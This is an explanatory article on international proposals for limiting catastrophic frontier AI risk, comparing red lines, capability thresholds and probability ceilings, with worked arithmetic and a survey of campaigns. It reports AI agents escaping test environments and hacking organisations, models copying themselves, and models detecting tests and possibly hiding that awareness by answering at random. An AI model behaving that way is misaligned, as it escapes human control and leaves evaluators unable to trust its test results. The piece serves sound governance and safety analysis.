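# Proposals for an internationally negotiated tolerable level of frontier AI risk

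## What an internationally agreed limit on AI risk would be

Under an internationally agreed limit on AI risk, states would jointly decide how much risk of catastrophe the most capable AI systems may create. Some researchers, campaigners and governments want such a limit because each company, and in some places each country, now decides this for itself. The limit could be an outright ban on a behaviour or use (a red line), a measured level of capability that requires safeguards or a halt (a capability threshold), or a maximum permitted probability of harm (a probability ceiling). As of 4 December 2026, no such limit exists.

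### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes a small change in the usual definition. A 2023 British government text compared systems with "today's most advanced models", but the 2024 version drops "today's", so the systems that count as frontier change as models improve. The paper's examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which newer models have long since surpassed. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore cover different systems each year without being amended. Unless its drafters provided for older systems, it would also stop covering them, even though being surpassed does not make them less dangerous.

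Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems or, at the extreme, human extinction. It combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In everyday speech, people often use "risky" to refer only to how bad the harm would be, so someone who calls AI risky may mean that a disaster would be terrible without meaning that it is likely.

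The technical meaning of "tolerable" comes from British nuclear regulation. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear plants. HSE then published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE defines an acceptable risk as one people are ready to take more or less as it stands. A tolerable risk is one they live with for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and wanting it reduced further if possible. An intolerable risk is so great, or its outcome so bad, that the regulator must refuse it.

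HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. It also warned that no benefit can make certain risks tolerable, and that society as a whole may tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to bear. The scheme is still central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) framework for decisions.

There are two boundaries, and the British nuclear figures that Koessler and colleagues quote show both. A plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further cut would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An international limit on AI risk would be the upper boundary, so a developer just below it would still have to work on reducing its risk. Writers on AI tend to confuse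 the two boundaries by asking what risk is "acceptable" when they mean the most that anyone should tolerate.

### The general form

A probability ceiling shows most clearly what negotiators would have to settle. In symbols:

P(harm of at least severity S within time T) ≤ p

An internationally agreed limit on AI risk would set a maximum probability, p, that AI causes harm of severity S or worse within a period T. To take invented values, S might be a million deaths, T one year and p 1 in 10,000. The chance that AI causes a million or more deaths in a given year would then have to be no higher than 1 in 10,000.

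Because the rule covers any event that kills "at least" a million people, it also covers extinction, and on its face it would allow the whole 1 in 10,000 to be a chance of extinction. Regulators in other fields usually avoid this problem by setting several pairs of S and p, with a lower probability for each larger death toll, and they plot the pairs on a chart of frequency against number of deaths. States could do the same and set a much smaller p for extinction.

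The formula has no definite meaning until negotiators decide which harm to count, how severe it must be, what period and unit the limit covers (one model, one company, one state or the whole world), and who judges. Drafters of a red line or a capability threshold face most of the same questions, even though neither specifies a probability p.

Deaths are the easiest harm to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with such easily counted harms while they develop measures for the rest. Permanent loss of human control is harder to measure because it might begin without any deaths, so the agreement would need to describe it in words instead of giving a number for S. Negotiators must also choose between a single ceiling for all harms and separate ceilings for harms such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. American regulators of rocket launches have tried both.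 They used to allow 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then changed to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same.

The agreement would also have to define what counts as harm from AI. Under the "but-for" test in law, a harm counts if it would not have happened without the model. This would include a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only marginally, so the agreement could cover only direct effects. A terrorist's use of a model would then count, but the hardship of a worker who loses a job to it would not. The area covered is simpler to define. American nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant for the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to society, but AI companies serve customers worldwide, so the area would have to be the world.

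Some of these harms, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, existed before AI. For such harms, it makes sense to limit the increase that AI causes, which the literature calls marginal risk. The limit has to be on the absolute increase, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than 5% more from sharks. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found developers measuring against different baselines: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company counts only the risk its new model adds to that of models already on the market, every increase can look small while the total keeps growing. A joint limit would need either one fixed baseline for all developers or a ceiling on the total risk.

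A shorter period covers less of the overall risk, so it calls for a smaller p. It can also leave out harms that arrive late. Twelve months would suit the business cycle, as Koessler and colleagues note, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and an attack three years after a model's release would fall outside that period. Drafters could fix this by counting harm in the year of release, however late it occurs, but the risk would then be harder to estimate.

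### Why the unit matters

A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds tiny. Suppose the world holds to it for 50 years, and each year's chance is independent of the others. The probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%, which is 1 in 200. That is the result if the ceiling applies to the whole world. If the same figure applies to each state, company or model, the total grows with their number. The counts in this table are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that everyone sits exactly at the ceiling and that the risks are independent.

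| The ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to | World total in one year | World total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| the whole world | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| each of 5 states | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| each of 10 companies | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| each of 50 models in use | 0.5% | 22% |

Real risks would overlap to some extent, because models share methods and weaknesses, and this would usually make the totals lower. The totals could not exceed the sum of the separate risks (25% in the last case). Even so, two governments could both announce that they had agreed to "1 in 10,000 a year" while one permitted more than forty times as much risk as the other over half a century.

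Other industries have a milder form of the same difficulty. The American limit on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is 1 in a billion per flight-hour, while the nuclear limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. That makes the aviation limit about 30 times stricter than the nuclear one, not 100,000 times as the raw figures suggest, though the two limits concern different harms. AI has no settled measure of exposure like the flight-hour or the reactor-year.

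A ceiling on each model's risk is easier to apply than a ceiling on the world total, because an inspector can examine one model and one company answers for it. But people care about the total. If a world ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year were shared equally among 50 models, each would get 1 in 500,000, and every new model would shrink the others' shares, so someone would have to allocate the shares. There is also no accepted way to check the total. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers decide risk by risk and often leave the adding-up implicit or omit it; few researchers have examined whether other industries' methods would apply to AI.

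The remaining question is who should choose p and who should estimate the left-hand side of the formula for an actual system. In American aviation, the regulator, not manufacturers, chooses the permitted frequency of catastrophic accidents, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to choose the limit for AI. A company that estimates the left-hand side for its own model has a reason to arrive at a low figure. It also lacks some of the evidence, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. In an international scheme, that intelligence would be spread across rival states, some of which would be reluctant to share it.

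### Why states would fix it jointly

The case for a joint limit is that frontier AI can harm people in countries that have no say in how much risk its developers take. A company can train a model in one country and offer it in most others, and an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack can cross any border. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Yet the developer decides how much risk to accept, subject at most to its home government. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, and it need never write that figure down. Imposing such a risk on people abroad conflicts with the principle HSE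 applied at home, that final judgements on tolerability belong to those who have to bear the risk and not to experts alone. A single state cannot solve this, because its limit does not bind developers abroad whose systems could harm its citizens. These points support joint control of some kind, but not necessarily a numerical limit. Part of the argument for a number is that a figure set in advance makes it harder for a company with a finished model to persuade itself that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

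Until mid-2026 few governments treated the matter as pressing. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) had suggested in March that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, were among the technology leaders who called for slower development.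 On 21 September 20 countries and the European Union jointly called for control of frontier models, and *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) set out the events that led up to it. The breaches are good evidence that leading developers could not keep their agents inside a test, but weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is one man's judgement, though it is some 250 times the 0.04% that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would reach over four years.

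The diplomacy since then has produced no limit. Ministers had already declared in Seoul in 2024 that they intended to identify thresholds of severe risk, and the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026 promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The text on Government.nl specifies no level of risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Those two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The understanding concerns command of armed force and does not address how much risk frontier AI may create. No written statement from the talks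 included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

For now, the closest thing to a limit is the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a threshold as a point at which to stop a release or further development, while others treat it as a point at which to add safeguards and continue.

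## Red lines, capability thresholds and probability ceilings

Suppose states agree that AI must not help anyone start a pandemic. They could write this as a red line, a capability threshold or a probability ceiling, and their choice would determine what an inspector has to look for. The clauses in this table are invented.

| Form | A possible clause | What would show a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
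| Red line | No AI system may give a user working instructions for making a pandemic pathogen. | One confirmed case | No amount of testing proves that a case will never occur |
| Capability threshold | Developers may not release a model that scores above 60% on a set virology test without agreed safeguards. | A score above 60% and no safeguards | The score is only a stand-in for the risk |
| Probability ceiling | AI may add no more than 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of an engineered pandemic. | An estimate above 1 in 1,000 | Estimates can differ widely, and events seldom settle which was right |

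### Red lines

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD blog post that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, separates red lines for uses of AI from red lines for the behaviour of AI systems. Bans on uses apply to people. If states forbid AI surveillance of public squares and a government does it anyway, there is ordinary evidence such as cameras, contracts and witnesses. Bans on behaviour instead apply to the design of the system, which must, for example, refuse to help with a biological weapon even when its user orders it to.

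Drafters then have to say where the forbidden behaviour begins. The OECD post suggests fixing one boundary where the behaviour is plainly acceptable and another where it plainly is not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This is hard for "power-seeking", because a system that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless job has in some sense sought power. According to the post, self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

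Even the red line on self-replication is disputed. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) claimed that existing systems could already copy themselves, although leading companies had reported that year that theirs could not. Whether a system has crossed the line depends heavily on how the line is worded. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts any case in which a system, without human help, creates a separate running copy of itself with the same functions. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 referred instead to replication "without explicit human approval or permission". A researcher who asks a system to copy itself has given permission, so the resulting copy would violate a ban based on the paper's definition but not one based on the ministers' wording. If the stricter ban had been in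 force in December 2024, states would have had to decide whether systems already in use were illegal.

### Capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, states would specify a test, a score and what must happen when a model reaches that score. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to draft thresholds that could apply to every company. They began with the companies' own rules on cyberattacks, which barely match. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

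Their replacement uses a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. A model crosses the lowest line if it completes all 32 even once with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). No model from before 2026 managed this. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10; both were released in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no line because someone has to defend a figure such as 5%, which makes it easier to dispute. Two models had already crossed the line by the time they published in July, so if states negotiate more slowly, models could cross a line before the states agree on it.

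Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds, since two successes fit a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. To stop one lucky run from triggering the rule, Anterola and colleagues count a breach only if the lower end of this range is above zero. But under the statistical method they chose (the Clopper–Pearson interval), a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. This is defensible, since a single success proves that the model can do the task. Missing a real capability is more worrying. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the inspector would record no breach. A model that fails with a budget of 100 million tokens may also succeed for an attacker who can pay for more, because results improve as the budget grows, with no sign of levelling off.

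A capability threshold can also fail even when the test result is accurate. A score does not show how many people will attempt an attack, how well their targets are defended or who can use the model. A model is more dangerous if its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model) than if only vetted customers have access. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate once developers no longer tie them to concrete accidents.

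Tests also become too easy as models improve. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, a widely used cyber test, so it can no longer show which strong models are more capable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that experts at their workshop worried about developers gaming tests and about models that can tell when someone is testing them. The paper also criticises the phrase "meaningful uplift", used for a model's help in making biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly suggests that such wording should be clear enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

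### Probability ceilings

Unlike red lines and capability thresholds, a probability ceiling directly limits how likely a catastrophe is. It would also take account of changes outside the AI system. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, for example, the estimated risk would rise even though no model had changed. A ceiling puts different dangers on one scale too, so states could see whether they were being stricter about pathogens than about cyberattacks.

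An inspector can never observe a breach of a probability ceiling. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 a year and a system's true risk were 1 in 100, a hundred times too high, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 90%, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the system met the ceiling. States would have to rely on a risk model, which sets out the steps from the system to the harm and attaches a probability or quantity to each, and they would need to agree on how to obtain those figures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little history to draw on and may fail in unprecedented ways.

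Companies have mostly avoided such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one framework that defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework scored 10% on expressing risk tolerance in probabilities because it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be.

### Using a ceiling to set capability thresholds

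Koessler and colleagues consider probability ceilings, which they call risk thresholds, more principled than capability thresholds because ceilings refer to the harm itself, but they think ceilings are harder to evaluate reliably. A regulator could use a ceiling directly, by estimating each system's risk and comparing it with the ceiling, as is usual in other industries. It could also use the ceiling indirectly, to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then test for those capabilities. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers define ceilings, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to develop or release.

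This moves the estimate to an earlier stage, when no company is waiting to release a finished model and outsiders have more time to check the estimate. The uncertainty remains, because a threshold derived from a bad estimate will also be bad.

Here is how the conversion might work, with invented numbers. Suppose that groups make five serious attempts a year to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, and that without AI each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A new model raises this to 0.3%. The model then adds

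5 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.01

catastrophes a year, or one a century. Now suppose that states allow a model to add at most 0.001 a year. (This is an expected number of catastrophes, but at such small values it is almost the same as a probability.) The largest permitted rise in the success rate is

0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002,

or 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.12%. The model exceeds the limit tenfold.

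No experiment could measure a rise that small directly. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.12% from 0.1% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430,000 attempts with the model and as many without it. Specialists would instead have to judge which score on some safer and easier test corresponds to a rise of 0.02 percentage points. This judgement, the weakest part of the scheme, would determine the score that states write into the agreement.

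The permitted rise also depends on the number of attempts. With 50 attempts a year instead of five, it would be 0.002 percentage points. A model might also encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled from five to ten while the success rate stayed at 0.1%, the model would add 0.005 catastrophes a year, five times the limit. A threshold based only on the success rate would miss this increase.

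Anterola and colleagues made a serious attempt at this kind of conversion, multiplying attempts, success rate and harm per success for each type of attack. They completed the calculation only for cyberattacks, using illustrative values they chose themselves. They say their cyber threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed, because it is based on the change from no completed attacks to some. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress. An estimate of harm did not set the threshold in any of the three fields, which is discouraging because this conversion is the step that Koessler and colleagues need most.

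The calculation was more useful for showing how much the terms of release matter. Under the paper's central assumptions, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what an openly available service provides to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Nobody has shown that any existing customer vetting scheme achieves this.

Other researchers disagree about how far to rely on capabilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) favours relying primarily on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an effective compromise, but accepts that probability ceilings could be a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods are developed. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to meet the chosen limit, so its preference for the more easily measured option is unsurprising, though it may be correct.

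*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out what researchers would need to turn verbal thresholds into probabilities. It proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the others, so the estimate reflects defences as well as the model's abilities. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that capability tests alone cannot show how large a risk is or whether the safeguards are proportionate to it. They also describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues for firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable in all circumstances and probabilities for everything else. This would combine red lines with probability ceilings, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a guarantee.

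### Dividing a world ceiling

Dividing a world ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year equally among 20 systems gives each system a share of 5 in a million a year. The total risk cannot exceed the ceiling if every system stays within its share and the 20 assessments cover every way a catastrophe could happen.

AI systems could together exceed a global risk ceiling even if each passed its own assessment. For example, the individual risks of 20 systems might add up to a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. If one prompt disabled the safeguards on all 20, they might together cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone, and an assessor who examined them one at a time would miss this risk. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 20,000 a year, the total risk could reach 1.5 in 10,000, which is 50% above the ceiling.

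Correlation can also make equal shares needlessly strict. If any one system could cause the catastrophe, but all 20 would always fail on the same occasion, equal shares would keep the world's risk to only 5 in a million. Each system could then have a risk of 1 in 10,000 without breaking the ceiling. Developers would therefore have an incentive to argue that their systems would fail together. If regulators believed them and allowed each system the higher risk, but the failures turned out to be independent, the world's risk would be about 1 in 500.

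Measuring the overlap would take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, and that ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated. By the same arithmetic, 20 AI systems form 190 pairs.

New entrants could also push the total risk over the ceiling. A twenty-first system with the same share would take it to 1.05 in 10,000. To prevent this, states could cut every share to about 4.8 in a million, refuse the newcomer or keep some of the ceiling in reserve from the start. Cutting the shares would be hard on developers who had already built their systems to the old figure, and it could not make a model safer once people had downloaded its weights. Refusing newcomers would favour countries that already have frontier companies. A reserve would mean smaller shares for everyone, and states would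 have to guess how many newcomers to expect.

Equal shares would also reward a company for dividing one system into two. States could instead allocate shares by how much each system contributes to the total, but they would first need to know each contribution. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which gathered experts to discuss common risk tiers, the variety of company schemes has made those contributions difficult to understand. Giving every system the same capability threshold and periodically re-estimating the world total might be simpler, but it would not guarantee that the total stays under the ceiling.

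### Whether red lines avoid probabilities

A red line can depend on a probability even if it contains no number. A ban on self-replication might not need a probability threshold if it only punished developers after a system had copied itself, but by then the copy might be beyond anyone's control. The OECD post therefore proposes that developers demonstrate "with high confidence", before release, that their systems will comply. It compares them to nuclear operators, who must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low. Nobody has yet specified what probability counts as "high confidence".

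The figure matters whether the developer claims that a system cannot copy itself or that it will not. To support the first claim, testers try to make the system copy itself and fail, but people with better tools or more money might still succeed. To support the second, they have to observe the behavior of a system that may be able to copy itself. Suppose they run 1,000 varied trials and see no copying. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per trial, which would mean 3,000 copies over a million real tasks. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without copying, all resembling real use. Even those trials would not cover jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a system's safeguards, because attackers search for them deliberately rather than finding them at random.

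If states demanded complete certainty, they would be setting a probability ceiling of zero, which no developer could show it had met. The OECD post says that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance even to a high standard of confidence, and that they should then redesign their systems. This position is consistent, but it would turn a ban on one behaviour into a ban on most of today's frontier AI, and governments should know that before they sign.

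Supporters of red lines can accept all of this and still think that bans are easier to negotiate and explain. States prohibited chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines without first agreeing on a tolerable number of deaths, and Jackson and colleagues count these treaties among the sources of the red-line approach. A minister can explain in one sentence why AI systems must not copy themselves without permission, but would need much longer to explain a limit of "five in a million per system per year" and why it is not four. Experts have shown some interest in drawing red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed meeting at which 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from governments and AI companies, worked on identifying unacceptable risks. They were not negotiating for their countries,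 so the meeting is weak evidence that states would sign an agreement.

The weapons treaties are a good precedent for bans on uses of AI, because they forbid things that people decide to do. They are a weaker precedent for bans on behaviour by AI systems, because a government knows whether it has ordered a stockpile of nerve gas, but a developer may not know whether its system can copy itself and is even less likely to know whether it will.

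States could first agree to ban a behaviour and leave a technical annex to specify how confident one must be that a system will comply. They would still have to negotiate the numbers later, and a lax annex could make the ban meaningless. But agreeing on the ban first could help, because any government that had publicly condemned self-replicating AI and then wanted a looser figure would have to argue for accepting a greater chance of it.

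## Limits proposed by researchers and campaigners

Most researchers and campaigners who want an international limit have proposed red lines or capability thresholds, and few have named a maximum probability of catastrophe. The clearest exception is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks people would accept a risk of extinction of about 1 in 100 million a year.

### The Beijing red lines

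In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risk. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
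- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of these bans are strict because they cover what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. The first requires both human approval and human assistance, so a system that could copy itself unaided would breach it even if a researcher had asked for the copy. The wording that ministers chose in Seoul two months later would allow this.

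Other words, such as "serious", "unduly" and "substantially", are vague. OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can attack a real organisation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether they crossed the IDAIS line depends on what counts as "serious" loss.

The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They could use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. When the evidence is inconclusive, the IDAIS rule would block a release that could go ahead if a regulator had to prove a breach. Even a million trials without a breach can leave doubt, so the rule could block many releases, depending on how much evidence counts as convincing.

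The Beijing statement does not specify who must be convinced. IDAIS took up enforcement at a meeting in Venice, whose participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to satisfy their domestic authorities. An international body could later set standards and verification methods.

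In the Beijing plan, an international audit would check whether each country's regulations met a global standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. Auditing regulations is easier than auditing every model, but a government that wants its own companies to lead has a reason to accept their claims too readily, and an auditor who reads only the regulations would not notice. The threat of losing market access would work only if the largest markets took part.

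*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This did not commit the officials to anything, but it suggests that the subject was open to discussion in Beijing.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, reported more than 200 signatories at the launch. By mid-2026 the call listed more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations. The people include Hinton, Bengio and Yao, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The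 French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign.

The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are already "operational" and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". They argue that waiting would leave less room to act, technically and politically. The campaign calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, because no state wants a disaster that crosses its borders.

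The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats and offers only examples. Its examples for uses of AI include bans on mass surveillance and on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons. Its examples for the behaviour of AI systems include bans on unauthorised self-replication and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. An open list makes it easier to gather signatures, since someone worried about child safety and someone worried about extinction can sign the same text. It also means that 300 signatures do not show that 300 people support any particular ban.

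The campaign leaves enforcement almost as open. It suggests that national regulators could license systems and that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify compliance, but it does not say how confident a developer must be that a system will stay within the red lines. It also describes some company rules as red lines already in operation, including OpenAI's promise to halt development above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule is a capability threshold, because development may resume once OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

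The campaign's timetable was less ambitious than its demand, because even if every step had succeeded, 2026 would have ended with the start of treaty negotiations rather than an enforceable agreement. The campaign hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva would define more in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would invite or launch negotiations on a treaty.

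Organisers did hold six workshops in five countries within six months, with officials from the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and elsewhere. They report that the same six subjects came up each time:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is modest evidence of agreement, because the campaign organized the workshops itself, and people who agree that cyberattacks are a problem may still disagree about which cyber capability to ban.

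As of 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, states had not agreed on any such red lines. The Geneva Dialogue took place, but the next one is not until May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States took part only at working level.

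Volker Türk, the UN rights chief, has urged states to agree on international red lines for AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The leaders who called for control of frontier models on 21 September instead asked UN members to explore an institution that would, among other things, convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). They did not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

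On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. His deadline falls almost eleven months after the campaign's. States could still adopt a resolution to open negotiations before the new year, but they could hardly draft an enforceable agreement and put it into operation by then.

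### Thresholds that a tester could apply

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, attempts the detail that the Global Call omits. It proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Some are catastrophic, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Others are serious but not catastrophic, such as discrimination and the loss of a "substantial number of jobs", so states negotiating only over catastrophic risks would not need thresholds for them.

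The paper's main principle is to leave a margin of safety by setting thresholds at a "substantial" increase in danger, before a "severe" one. For some risks, it recommends that testers ignore a model's safeguards, because users can often defeat them. It also recommends comparing what people can do with the model to what they could do without AI, not only to what existing models allow. The paper holds that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators may weigh benefits against smaller risks.

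The researchers propose treating a model as intolerable if it raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The same figure applies when experts grade attack plans for accuracy or completeness. If testers compare novices with experts instead, the threshold is halfway between their scores. For example, if novices score 20% and experts 80%, a model that lifts novices to 50% reaches the threshold. The 25-point figure matches an early-warning level that Anthropic had used.

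This is a much looser limit than it first appears. Suppose that an attack has four stages and that a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. A model that adds 24 points at every stage raises the overall chance to

0.34^4 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3%. The attack is now more than 130 times as likely to succeed, and the model has crossed no threshold. The paper does tell testers to consider how capabilities combine, but the 25-point rule itself takes no account of it.

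The researchers did not set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe directly because estimates of it are so uncertain. As an example, they cite an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Even that range, which spans more than a factor of 20, drew heavy criticism. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that developers can use now.

Another proposed threshold concerns deception. The researchers would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell whether it is in a test or in real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is safe. Such a model might behave well only when tested, so its other test results would no longer be trustworthy. A model that guesses at random would be right half the time, and about 200 trials are enough to tell 60% from 50% fairly reliably, so this threshold is far easier to test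 than a tiny change in the probability of a pandemic.

But a model could hide its awareness by deliberately answering at random, which would score 50%. The researchers admit this, call the 60% threshold preliminary and advise regulators to rely mainly on a qualitative rule against models that can "substantially and persistently" deceive their evaluators. Some current models may also already be intolerable under the 60% rule. Bengio told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them, dpa-AFX reported, but he gave no success rate.

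The paper is inconsistent on self-replication. Its text recommends a threshold several levels before a model can copy itself, but its table of thresholds includes the ability to self-replicate.

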